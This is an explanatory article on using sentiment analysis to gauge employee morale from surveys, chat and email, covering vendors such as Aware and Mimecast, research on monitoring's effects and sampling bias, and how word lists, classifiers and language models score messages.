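# Sentiment analysis of employee communications: how it works, how reliable it is, and what managers can decide from it

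## What employers score and what they hope to learn

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge whether a piece of text is positive, negative or neutral in tone. Companies first used it mainly to scan customers' social media posts for opinions of their products. Employers now apply it to what their staff write, including survey comments, work reports, email, and messages on chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The software gives each text a sentiment score, a number or label for how positive or negative it is. Employers use many of these scores to try to infer morale, meaning how a group of employees feels about its work and its employer.

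That inference can go wrong in two ways. First, the software may make a labelling error, which means it labels a message differently from a careful human reader. Second, even a correctly labelled message may be a poor guide to how its writer feels about the job, so a tool that made no labelling errors could still mislead a manager about morale. Expressed sentiment is the feeling a careful reader would find in the text, while felt sentiment is what the writer feels, which is usually learned by asking them.

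### From a message to a decision

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees in 100 teams. Some teams have four members, and a few have more than thirty. On a Tuesday afternoon, someone on a support team posts in the team's Slack channel: "Great, the release slipped again. There goes another weekend."

Mimecast's *Slack Sentiment Analysis*, a vendor's guide, describes five steps. The software extracts a message from Slack through a data connection, then removes irrelevant and low-quality material. Language-processing software analyses the wording and then assigns a score, such as −0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. Finally, the software combines the score with others and reports the result.

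Suppose the team's 120 messages that week average +0.05, down from the usual +0.20. The team's line dips on the dashboard, a page of charts for managers. The head of department sees the dip and has to decide whether to ask the team about it, move a deadline, speak to the team's manager or wait another week.

The chart doesn't show the lost weekend. If the software had taken "Great" literally and scored the message +0.6, the average would have been only 0.01 higher, and nobody would have noticed. In a small team with 12 messages that week, the same mistake would have raised the average by 0.1. Even a correct score doesn't show whether the writer is sick of the job or was just cross for an afternoon. Colleagues who are equally fed up may have posted nothing, perhaps because their manager is in the channel.

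### What "morale" covers

In practice, employers who want to know about morale measure one of several narrower things. Job satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of the job, which a survey might measure by asking "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your work?" Engagement is roughly the energy and commitment a person brings to the work, though definitions vary. Nextgov's 2017 article *Employers Are Creepily Analyzing Your Emails and Slack Chats* called it "a nebulous measure of commitment and motivation". Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, detachment from the job and a sense of achieving little, which builds up under long stress at work. Daily mood is how someone feels today, and it can change after a bad night's sleep.

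A person can score high on some of these and low on others. A nurse may be devoted to her patients, unhappy with her pay, close to burnout, and cheerful on Friday because the shift went well. A raise might improve her satisfaction but not her exhaustion, and an employer with a single "morale" number can't tell the two apart. Vendors often don't separate these measures either. Mimecast, for example, offers the same Slack scores as a view of morale, engagement and satisfaction. Productivity is different from all of these. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, quotes Anna Tavis, who heads the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, as saying that people may be engaged but "they're not necessarily productive".

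The tone of a chat message is most obviously linked to the writer's mood at that moment. Researchers have to test whether it also tracks states that change more slowly, even if a vendor calls its score "morale".

### Active and passive listening

Human resources departments call the whole activity "employee listening". Active listening means asking employees directly, by survey, interview or open question. Employers have run attitude surveys since the 1920s. Passive listening means scoring text, such as chat messages or email, that employees wrote for another purpose. Survey comments count as active listening even when software scores them, because employees wrote them in answer to a question.

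Vendors also distinguish listening from monitoring. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, says that listening is disclosed, aggregated and free of penalties, while monitoring is often secret and punitive. His example of listening is a company that tells staff it will collect the chat from a quarterly webinar to learn, in aggregate, which topics matter to them. By this definition the difference lies in the employer's conduct, so the same software could serve either purpose. A 2026 lawsuit by 26 Meta employees alleges that the company used messaging and email data in scores that decided layoffs.

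### The products

An early example was Vibe, a Slack add-on that the Tokyo company AIR was selling in 2017. It looked for keywords and emoji and sorted a team's mood into five emotions: happiness, irritation, disapproval, disappointment and stress. The Next Web (2017) described a timeline that plotted these emotions together with engagement. According to TechRepublic's *A new Slack add-on notifies your boss of potential problems* (2017), Vibe scanned public channels, and a bot alerted managers when morale seemed to change. Nextgov pointed out that ambiguous wording was a problem because "I hate my job" and "I hated my last job" share most of their words.

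Aware, a company founded in Ohio in 2017, worked on a much larger scale. Field reported in *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (CNBC, 2024) that Aware held about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees, and that its typical customer had about 30,000 staff. New clients waited about two weeks while the models trained on their messages to learn what was normal there. Clients could then compare reactions to a new policy across groups, for example by age or region.

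The article is good evidence that large employers use AI to analyze staff messages, but weak evidence that many of them do so to measure morale. Aware said that Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks used its technology for governance, risk and compliance, which made up about 80% of Aware's business. AstraZeneca told Field that it did not use the sentiment tool. Of the companies in the article, only Delta Air Lines confirmed that it tracked sentiment, which it did to gather feedback from employees and others.

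Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, said the sentiment tool could not show individual names. A separate tool for investigations could, in cases such as violent threats that the client had defined in advance. The email-security company Mimecast bought Aware in August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools*, 2024) and still supports it. Mimecast's April notice to administrators, *Aware* (2026), lists three modules called Spotlight, Signal, and Search & Discover. Spotlight tracks sentiment, trending topics and toxic behaviour. Search & Discover is for investigations, and a Mimecast datasheet (2024) lists filters for positive, negative or neutral sentiment alongside filters for user and group. The promise of anonymity therefore covers only one product, because another from the same company includes both sentiment labels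 and named users in its search tool.

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since widened what vendors offer. Vibe reported five emotions for a team. Mimecast advertises written summaries alongside its sentiment analysis. Granger told Human Resources Director that employers can now find out how people feel about a particular issue, how strong the emotion is and what the person intends to do. The first claim is fairly modest, since these models can usually distinguish a complaint about parking from one about pay. Identifying intentions is a more ambitious claim, and it comes from a company that sells such tools.

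### How common the practice is

No independent survey seems to have counted the employers that score messages to gauge morale. The nearest figures measure something wider.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research service, analyses a telephone survey of 70,316 people across the EU. Twelve per cent of workers said their employer used digital tools to monitor calls or emails, ranging from 6% in Sweden and Finland to 25% in Malta. The survey had no question about scoring for tone. The researchers acknowledge that the true share may be higher, because workers could report only the monitoring they knew about.

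The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed employers instead, asking more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries which of fifteen kinds of management software their firms used. One kind was software that monitors the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". In the US, 55% of firms monitor conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.

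The 55% is not the share of US firms that score morale, because the item also covers firms that search email for leaked secrets and call centres with the kind of tool that Equitable Growth (2026) describes, which tracks tone and emotion in calls with customers. More than three quarters of US managers also reported ten or more of the fifteen tools, which may partly reflect a readiness to tick every box.

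### The case for passive listening

Proponents start from real weaknesses in surveys. Many employers survey staff only once or twice a year, so a drop in a team's morale in February may not show up until autumn. *WELD* (2025), a paper on facial expressions in the workplace, notes that surveys are also open to recall bias (errors in what people remember) and give at best one reading a week. Researchers can get finer detail by repeatedly asking people about their mood while they work, a method called experience sampling. But the prompts burden people and can change the moods being studied, and such studies rarely last more than four weeks. By contrast, employees already produce large numbers of timestamped chat messages in their normal work.

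Tavis goes further and calls the survey a one-time snapshot with so much noise that "it's very inaccurate". She expects data from communication tools to replace much of what surveys do now. Granger, more moderately, wants employers to combine survey answers, written comments and data on behaviour, because each contains different information and the three together predict resignations or performance better than any one alone.

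Sentiment analysis tools can also reduce the work of reading survey comments. If each of the invented firm's 1,000 employees writes two comments in a survey, someone has to read 2,000 comments. Robin Erickson, who leads human capital research at The Conference Board, a business research group, told Green that AI now groups such answers into themes that teams once tallied by hand. This is probably the most solid part of the case for these tools, and it doesn't require access to anyone's chat messages.

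*A surprisingly high number of workers say they’re okay with their employer* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported a Qualtrics survey in which 43% of respondents said they would "probably" or "definitely" share work messages and email to help fix problems at work. The other 57% gave a different answer, even though the question described sharing as voluntary and tied it to a benefit.

Passive listening cannot show why sentiment has changed. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Green that it can pick up a drop in a team's tone without revealing whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it, and she advises employers to use both methods. In Erickson's example, staff turnover rises from 8% to 10%, and the employer has to ask people whether they mean to stay, and why, to learn whether one bad manager is the cause. Slow feedback may not be the main problem either,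 since an employer that does little with a yearly survey will not necessarily do more with a daily chart. In figures from the survey company Perceptyx, 71% of employees say their organisation shares survey results, 59% say it makes action plans and 51% say improvements followed.

### How to judge a measure

A few standard measurement terms help managers judge whether a sentiment score deserves their attention. In the examples, 50 of the invented firm's 1,000 employees are burnt out.

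| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions | The software scores the same 500 messages twice and gives 490 of them the same label |
| Validity | How far a measure captures what its makers say it measures | A "morale" score is high in the teams whose members like working there, and low where they do not |
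| Correlation (r) | How closely two measures rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation | At r = 0.8, teams with higher scores usually report higher satisfaction; at r = 0.1 the score is almost no guide |
| Mean absolute error | The average gap between estimate and true value, ignoring direction | The software puts three people's satisfaction at 3.5, 4 and 2 out of 5; they report 4, 3 and 2.5, so the error is 0.67 |
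| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a test flags | The software flags 35 of the 50 burnt-out employees: 70% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that a test leaves unflagged | It leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged: 90% |
| Base rate | How common a condition is before any test | 50 in 1,000: 5% |

A reliable score is not necessarily valid. Software that marks every message containing "deadline" as negative will do so consistently, but it will mostly measure who has deadlines. The usual check is to compare the score with an accepted measure of the same thing, such as a job satisfaction survey. Agreement between the two is called convergent validity. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since people disagree about the tone of a message roughly 15% of the time, according to Aware's own research, cited by Mimecast.

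Correlation measures how closely the software's ratings rise and fall with employees' true answers, while mean absolute error measures how far the ratings are from those answers on average. If the software rated every employee's satisfaction exactly one point too low, it would rank the employees correctly and the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error would be one point.

Sensitivity and specificity need to be read together, because a test that flags all 1,000 employees has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The base rate also matters. If 50 of the 1,000 employees are burnt out, a program that never flags anyone would classify 95% of them correctly but find none of the burnt-out ones.

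## Which messages to use, and how monitoring changes them

The text an employer chooses to score largely determines whose feelings the score can reflect. A hospital that scores email, for example, will learn something about its office staff but very little about staff on the wards.

### Who writes what, and for whom

| Text | Who writes it, and for whom | How much concerns the job | Who or what is missing |
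|---|---|---|---|
| Survey comments | Employees who answer the survey and fill in the comment box, for HR and senior managers | Nearly all | People who skip the survey or doubt that it is anonymous |
| Daily reports | Everyone who has to file one, for their direct manager | Nearly all, but tasks more than feelings | Few people, but many complaints |
| Public chat channels | Often a talkative minority, for colleagues and managers | A good deal, mixed with links, jokes and lunch plans | Quiet staff, and staff who don't work at a screen |
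| Private messages | Colleagues who trust each other, for each other | Varies widely | People who talk on their own phones instead |
| Email | Desk staff, for named recipients who may include clients | Most, as requests and arrangements | Shop-floor, ward and field staff |
| Public employer reviews | Current and former employees who choose to post, for job seekers | Nearly all | Most of the workforce |

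Survey comments are usually the best place to start, because nearly every sentence is about work and the writers meant their employer to read it. However, many employees leave the comment box empty. If 600 of the invented firm's 1,000 employees answer a survey and 250 of them add a comment, the comments come from a quarter of the staff. Employees who expect nothing to change have little reason to comment. What people write also depends heavily on whether the question is fully open or steers them towards a topic.

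Daily reports leave out few people, because everyone on the team has to file one. Researchers in Japan have tested them against what workers say they feel. Their weakness is that the writer's own manager reads them. A report such as "Finished the stock count, two pallets missing" can be good without expressing any feeling.

Chat contains more feeling, but much of that feeling has nothing to do with the employer. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers emotions. One of them, an insurance claims adjuster, said he might be upset at his desk because of bad news about a relative, or because a favourite television character had gone. Private messages probably contain more of this unrelated feeling than public channels do. They are also likely to be more candid about the job, and staff would least expect a manager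 to see them.

Email leaves out people in jobs that don't require it. Estévez-Mujica and Quintane (2018), in *E-mail communication patterns and job burnout*, studied an Italian company with 212 employees. Over five months, 52 of them neither sent nor received any internal email other than mass mailings. Many of the company's staff built prototypes on a manufacturing line and didn't need to use email.

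Reviews on public sites such as Glassdoor are entirely about the job, and their anonymity makes it hard for an employer to punish the writer. It also makes it hard to match a review to a team. The writer may have left two years ago, and an employer can encourage contented staff to post.

Before scoring anything, it makes sense to count how many people in each team, job type and shift wrote at least one message in the past month. Someone should then read a couple of hundred randomly chosen messages and note how many are about work. If the night shift makes up 20% of the staff but wrote only 3% of the messages, the score won't represent the night shift, however good the software is.

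### Why work messages hide feeling

People write to a boss differently from how they talk about one. An employee who is unhappy about doing a fourth revision may still write "Happy to take another look." A careful reader who saw only that message would call it neutral or mildly positive, and software that did the same would be labelling the text correctly, even though the employee felt something different when writing it.

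Professional manners have a similar effect among equals. Colleagues who are furious with each other rarely write "I am furious". They write shorter messages, drop the greeting, or copy in a manager. Someone who knows them both will notice these changes, but a program that scores one message at a time has little evidence of their anger.

Some complaints never reach a system the employer can read. A call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that everyone there complained about the software that tracked their emotions through their webcams, but only in person, so that the company would have no record. An employer searching the centre's chat for these complaints would have found very little. Office staff can also keep complaints off company systems by using a WhatsApp group on their personal phones.

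AI writing assistants also affect how much of a writer's feeling shows in the text. Suppose an employee types "this deadline is ridiculous and I'm sick of it" and asks an assistant to make the message professional. The assistant changes it to "I have some concerns about the timeline and would welcome a chance to discuss it." Even a perfect reader couldn't recover the anger from the new message. If a whole company uses the same assistant, an update that makes its drafts a little warmer could raise every team's score in the same week, with no change in how anyone feels. An employer that sees all its teams' scores move together should check for a software change before looking for a change in morale.

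Employees are also starting to write with machine readers in mind. Staff are under increasing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). Messages written to be searchable later are likely to be fuller and more explicit about the task, but probably no franker about the writer.

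### When the unhappy stop posting

Missing writers do more than leave gaps. They can push the average the wrong way.

One team at the invented firm has ten people, and in March each of them posts ten messages a week. Seven people are content, and their messages average +0.30. The other three are unhappy, and theirs average −0.20. The team's 100 weekly messages therefore average +0.15.

By May the three have largely given up complaining and post only two messages a week each, in the same tone as before. The other seven have become slightly gloomier and now average +0.25. Nobody writes more cheerfully than in March, yet the 76 remaining messages average +0.21 and the line on the dashboard goes up. The average rises because the unhappy three wrote 30% of the team's messages in March and only 8% in May.

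An analyst can partly fix this by averaging each person's messages first and then averaging the ten people's scores. The team's score then falls from +0.15 in March to +0.115 in May. But this fix fails once the three stop writing altogether. The only scores left are from the other seven, who average +0.25, so the team looks happier than it did in March by either method. The only remaining sign is the drop from 100 messages by ten people to 70 messages by seven.

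A sentiment chart should show how many people wrote messages next to the score. That number can drop just because people are on holiday or have a report to finish, but any drop means that this month's average and last month's cover different groups of people.

### What email patterns can add

If silence is informative, when and to whom people write might be informative too, even without the content of their messages. Estévez-Mujica and Quintane based their study of the Italian research and development company on this idea. They collected the sender, recipient and time of its internal emails from January to May 2015, but none of the content. They excluded emails to more than four people, reasoning that a mass mailing makes no particular demand on anyone. On 25 May, employees filled in the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire about exhaustion and disengagement, with answers on a scale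 from 1 to 7.

The researchers left out the production staff who did not regularly need email, anyone who had sent fewer than ten emails, and one person who had sent more than 3,700. That left 57 people with complete data, who had exchanged 52,190 emails. Just over half were managers or executives, and 79% were men.

Burnout was not clearly related to the number of emails people received, the number they sent, or the balance between the two, but it was clearly related to three other patterns.

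- People who sent more email at night, at weekends and on holidays were less burnt out. One standard deviation more of it (a standard deviation is a common yardstick for how much people differ) went with a burnout score about half a point lower on the seven-point scale.
- People who emailed a wider circle of colleagues were also less burnt out, by about 0.3 points.
- People with frequent two-way email with several superiors were more burnt out, by about 0.4 points.

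The finding about late email contradicted one of the researchers' hypotheses, that email outside office hours would go with exhaustion. A manager at this company who treated midnight emails as the warning sign would have worried about the wrong people. The researchers suggest that burnt-out employees may protect themselves by switching off in the evening, or that people who clear their inbox at night may feel more in control of their work. They measured burnout only once, so they can't tell whether the burnout or the email habits came first.

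Together with age, sex and rank, the email patterns explained 34% of the differences in burnout between employees, 37% of the differences in exhaustion and 19% of those in disengagement. Age, sex and rank alone explained 12% of the differences in burnout, so adding the email patterns raised the figure from 12% to 34%. The result about superiors is less reliable than it looks. Two-way email with superiors had almost no correlation with burnout on its own (r = 0.07), and a relation appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors. With 57 people, a few unusual cases can produce or remove a result like that. The late-email result is more reliable, because the correlation was r = −0.40 before any adjustment.

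Estévez-Mujica and Quintane then tried to identify individuals. Eight of the 57 had burnout scores more than one standard deviation above the average. The model flagged all eight, along with three of the other 49, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 94%. It did much worse on disengagement, correctly flagging seven of nine people but wrongly flagging 11 of the other 48.

Those burnout figures are too good to rely on. The researchers tested the model on the same 57 people they had used to build it, and report no test on anyone else. They had also tried several versions of some measures and kept whichever predicted burnout best. Their statistical method limits overfitting (when a model learns the quirks of its sample), but they say the risk remains. The cut-off for "high" burnout works out at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, the midpoint, and nobody in the sample had an extreme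 score. The model identified people who were more worn down than their colleagues, but it is unknown whether it could identify someone who was seriously burnt out.

Still, patterns have an advantage over wording in a workplace where everyone is courteous, because a courteous email and a seething one count the same. Email to superiors is a good example, since people probably guard their words most there. Patterns may also show the kind of withdrawal that made the invented team's average rise.

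These patterns don't show why someone's behavior changed, though. Someone whose circle of contacts shrinks may be burnt out, or may have moved to a project with three people on it. The patterns are also slow to reveal problems. When the researchers gave more weight to recent emails, the predictions got weaker, and when they used only one month of data, the late-email result was no longer statistically significant. A tool built this way might detect a problem that lasts for months, but not one that lasts a week. The researchers recommend it only as a first step, followed by interviews or questionnaires. They left the content of emails for future work, so we can't tell from their study whether combining wording and patterns would work better than using either alone.

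### What people do when they know

The examples so far have assumed that people write much as they would if nobody were scoring their messages. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, has said that message monitoring has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". The claim is plausible, and the best evidence for it comes from people describing their own behaviour.

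Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 workers in 2021. Six knew that their employer already used emotion AI, software that infers feelings from faces, voices, text or signals from the body. Most of these six worked with the public, and the systems they described mainly analysed video and voice. The other nine imagined emotion AI being added to whatever monitoring they already had.

Several of them had learnt to hide or fake emotions. A teacher said that software analysed her face and voice during remote lessons. She disagreed with some of the automated lesson plans and didn't want her employer to know, so she controlled her expression and lowered her voice. She said the employer also used the results to coach teachers on how they ought to feel about the plans, and warned that some might not be rehired. A customer service representative got a prompt to smile more when the software rated her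 as not perky enough. She had to stay upbeat even with customers who insulted her for being a Black woman.

Sociologists call this emotional labour, which means producing or suppressing feelings because the job requires it. Shop assistants and nurses did it long before monitoring software existed. The people Roemmich and colleagues interviewed did it partly to satisfy their employer, but also to keep their real feelings private. An employer that promises never to punish a low score weakens the first motive but may not affect the second.

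A larger survey gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults, who had first read short scenarios in which emotion AI might be useful at work. About 51% raised concerns about privacy, and a third feared that employers would use the results for unfair decisions such as firing people or refusing promotions. Only 7.6% wrote that they would change their behaviour, including one who said she would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software". Another 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting.

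The 7.6% is a poor estimate of how many people would try to fool the software. It may be too low because the questions were about benefits and concerns, so it counts only people who brought up their own behaviour unprompted. It may also be too high, because people can say they would do this much more easily than they can keep it up every working day. About 31% of respondents, however, thought the technology could help employers notice health problems and offer support, and one person with bipolar depression said it would benefit them "100%".

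Employees can fake cheerfulness more easily in text than on camera. They can reread a chat message before sending it, add "thanks so much!" and a party emoji, or ask an AI assistant to make it sound enthusiastic. If managers' bonuses depend on the team's score, the managers have a reason to encourage this, or to start a channel for congratulations. It would be hard to tell from the scores alone whether the cheerfulness was real.

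Neither Roemmich and colleagues nor Corvite and colleagues measured how much employees change their messages after learning of the scoring, because neither compared messages from before and after. Their interviewees and respondents described what they did, mostly with their faces and voices, or what they expected to do. The interviews give good reason to expect a shift in tone, but we can't tell from them whether it would be 0.02 or 0.2 on the dashboard. An employer could measure the shift directly by announcing the scoring to different teams on different dates, chosen at random, and then comparing the wording, the number of messages and the answers to an anonymous survey.

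### What monitoring does to the people monitored

There is far more research on how monitoring affects satisfaction, stress and performance. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, cover all kinds of electronic monitoring, including cameras, call recording and keystroke counting.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. Monitored people reported more stress than unmonitored ones (r = 0.19) and a stronger sense that their privacy was being invaded (r = 0.34). Monitoring had a close to zero relation with job satisfaction (r = −0.02) and overall performance (r = 0.05). Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples and found slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10),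 slightly more stress (r = 0.11) and no relation with performance (r = −0.01). They also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour (r = 0.09), such as slacking off or wasting the company's resources, which monitoring is partly meant to prevent. König's later review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), also describes the overall effect on performance as neutral.

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its workforce, then at r = 0.11, roughly 54 of every 100 monitored employees would have above-average stress, compared with 46 of every 100 unmonitored ones. At r = 0.19, the figures would be about 58 and 42. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies, in which students might sort pegs for five minutes, probably understate the effects, so they may be somewhat larger in real workplaces.

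For sentiment analysis, the direction of monitoring's effects may matter more than their size. If monitoring makes people slightly more stressed but also makes them write slightly more cheerfully, their sentiment scores will rise while they feel worse, and the employer will take the rise as good news. Neither meta-analysis can confirm that monitoring makes people write more cheerfully, since neither looked at wording.

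### Does it help to call it listening?

Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that these harms come from secret, punitive monitoring, not from listening that is disclosed, aggregated and free of penalties. He said employers have to earn the right to listen by showing that they act on survey feedback before they start collecting messages. He warned that an employer that listens without telling people what it does with the results will lose their trust at once and take years to win it back. If an employer does all this properly, he thinks the messages it collects will reveal a great deal about how staff "really feel".

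The research on attitudes partly supports him. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Purpose also seemed to matter, with worse attitudes when monitoring was meant to judge performance (r = −0.20). Attitudes looked worse still when no purpose was stated (r = −0.27), but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Monitoring meant to help people develop went with better attitudes (r = 0.20), but that figure comes from only three samples, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.26 to 0.61. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary from Ethical Systems, also reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish.

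The findings on stress are less encouraging. Ravid and colleagues found similar levels of extra stress whether monitoring was meant to judge performance, to keep records and protect safety, or had no particular purpose. None of the studies of developmental monitoring, the kind closest to what Granger describes, had measured stress. Developmental monitoring may therefore cause no stress, but the studies they pooled can't show whether it does.

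Ravid and colleagues class monitoring as less invasive when it reports on groups instead of individuals, so a team-level mood score is milder than an individual one. But they also treat thoughts and feelings as the most invasive thing an employer can monitor, ahead of location or typing speed, so even a team score is highly invasive in that respect. Employees also have to trust that their scores are aggregated, because they can't see the settings. The supplier of a product that shows managers only team averages may also supply one that searches messages by name, as Mimecast does.

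The promise of no penalties has the same problem, because what people write depends on what they believe will happen. At the call centre in Roemmich and colleagues' interviews, the employer disclosed the webcam tracking and asked for consent, but staff felt they had to sign to keep their jobs, and one colleague who didn't sign had to leave. Another colleague's performance review drew on emotion data that suggested dissatisfaction, and managers began to doubt whether that person was up to the role. This was monitoring by Granger's definition, but the staff could only find that out afterwards. People who have worked somewhere like that, or heard about it from a friend, will probably write carefully for the next employer too, however good its intentions.

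Telling employees that their messages are scored is the fairest of Granger's conditions, and the rules on giving notice may require it anyway. But it also leads people to watch their words, however well the scheme is run. The most candid messages would come from staff who didn't know about the scoring, and Granger rightly rules out scoring them in secret. His claim about how people "really feel" therefore needs evidence that employees who know about the scoring, and trust it, still write as they did before. The studies of attitudes don't provide that evidence, because workers may resent a scheme less and still be careful about what they type.

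His advice to earn trust first is sound, but it would rule out many employers, because few employees in Perceptyx's figures saw improvements after a survey.

An employer that goes ahead can look for signs that people have changed how they write. After the announcement, it can track how many people post, how many messages each person sends and what share of messages score as negative, and compare these with an anonymous survey. If the chat score rises over three months while the survey score does not change, the most likely explanation is that people have become more careful or that the unhappy ones are posting less. If both scores rise, morale is more likely to have improved.

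Granger's example, the chat from a quarterly webinar, is much easier to justify than reading Slack all year. Staff know when the webinar starts and ends, they are writing to the company, and anyone who would rather not take part can say nothing. A social worker interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues made nearly the same distinction. She didn't object to an employer asking how she felt, since she could choose whether to answer, but she disliked the idea of someone studying how she wrote to work out her feelings.

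## How software turns a message into a sentiment score

Once an employer chooses which messages to use, software gives each one a label or a number. It can count words from a list, apply a classifier trained on messages people labelled, or send the message to a large language model with written instructions. Three invented messages from the firm's chat show where these methods differ.

- A sarcastic message: "Great, the release slipped again. There goes another weekend."
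- A technical message: "Can someone kill the failing job? It's blocking the build." (A "job" here is a program running in the background.)
- A polite complaint: "Thanks for sending this over. It would really help to get these requests before Friday evening."

A careful reader would call the sarcastic message negative, the technical one neutral and the polite complaint mildly negative.

### Word lists

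A word list gives each emotional word a score. In a small invented list, "great" might be worth +3, "thanks" and "help" +2 each, "failing" −2 and "kill" −3. The software looks up every word in the message and adds the scores. Most lists come with rules for negation and emphasis. In this list, "not" reverses the score of the next word, so "not great" is worth −3. "Really" moves the next word's score one point further from zero, so "really help" is worth +3.

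With this list, all three messages get the wrong score. The sarcastic message scores +3 because "great" is the only word in it that the list contains. The technical message scores −5, and the polite complaint scores +5, the highest of the three.

Software usually tidies the text before scoring it. *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps, which include changing capitals to lower case, removing web links, replacing smileys with words and deleting very common words such as "the". Deleting common words can cause errors, because some standard lists of them include "not", and removing it turns "not great" into "great".

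Word lists do have the advantage that anyone can see where a score came from. If "kill" causes trouble, the firm can take it off the list, and the same message will get the same score next year. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since language models are more accurate but it is hard to see how they reach a label. The difference in accuracy is large. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) cites research in 12 languages in which scores from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for word lists.

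### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, people first label hundreds or thousands of messages. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its labels match the human labels as often as possible. For a new message, the classifier calculates a probability for each label, such as 70% negative, 25% neutral and 5% positive, and reports the most likely label.

Early classifiers worked from word counts. Later ones start with a transformer, such as Google's BERT, which is a neural network that takes the surrounding words into account and is already trained on a huge amount of general text. Training it further on labelled messages is called fine-tuning.

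The result depends heavily on the training data. A classifier trained on film reviews would probably label "kill the failing job" negative. One trained on programmers' messages would be less likely to, because many of those messages use "kill" neutrally. Either classifier might label the polite complaint positive, because most messages that open with "Thanks" are positive. The sarcastic message could get a positive or negative label.

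Software engineers' messages used to be the standard example of text that general tools misread, so researchers built tools for that field. *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) lists SentiStrength-SE and Senti4SD among the early ones. The problem has since become much smaller. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) compared five models fine-tuned on software text with general models, using seven collections of text that included code-review comments, developers' chat and app reviews. One general model, trained on the sentiment of tweets, finished in the top group alongside two of the fine-tuned ones.

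The fine-tuned models still did better on the most technical text. Alfayez and Binkhonain used the F1 score, which combines the share of messages given a label that deserve it with the share of deserving messages that get it (1 is perfect). On comments from the code-sharing site GitHub, the fine-tuned models scored 0.92 to 0.94 and the tweet model scored 0.79. On developers' chat, the tweet model scored 0.95 and the fine-tuned models scored 0.38 to 0.84, but that test had only 21 messages. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports a similar split for software text, where large general models do better when labelled examples are scarce and small fine-tuned models do better when they are plentiful. Most employers have a lot of chat but no labelled examples, so a general model is usually the sensible place to start.

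### Language models with written instructions

A language model receives the instructions and the message as one piece of text. It calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. If the instructions ask for one of four labels, the software picks the answer from those probabilities. The firm doesn't have to label thousands of messages first, but it needs some labelled messages to check the results.

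The word-list results below follow from the invented list. The other two columns show what each method would probably do.

| Message | Careful reader | Word list | Classifier trained on programmers' messages | Language model with clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | Negative | Positive | Could go either way | Negative |
| Technical | Neutral | Negative | Neutral | Neutral |
| Polite complaint | Mildly negative | Positive | Probably positive | Negative, if the instructions ask about workload |

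The language model does better because the whole message affects the label. "There goes another weekend" changes what "Great" means, and "build" makes it clear what kind of job someone wants killed. The instructions can also settle cases that a word list can't, as in this sample prompt:

> You will receive one message from a workplace chat and the three messages before it. Label only the last message, based on what its writer expresses about their own workload, including working hours and deadlines. Choose "negative" if the writer expresses dissatisfaction with the workload, even politely or as a joke. Choose "positive" if the writer expresses satisfaction with it. Choose "no view" if the writer expresses no opinion of it. Words such as "kill" and "fail" are not complaints when they describe software. Choose "unclear" if two careful readers could reasonably choose different labels. Ignore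 pasted error messages and other people's opinions. Give the label, then copy the words that support it.

A good output for the sarcastic message would be "Negative: There goes another weekend". For the technical message, it would be "No view", with no supporting words. For the polite complaint, it would be "Negative: before Friday evening".

The prompt specifies workload because a general question about tone mixes opinions on different subjects. "The new manager is lovely but I'm drowning" is positive about the manager and negative about the workload, and a general score might put it near zero. Iacus and Porro (2025), in *Job Satisfaction Through the Lens of Social Media*, also scored a specific target. They used a fine-tuned language model on 2.6 billion American tweets and counted only those that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction with a job. A firm that wants to know about workload,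 pay and managers can ask about each separately.

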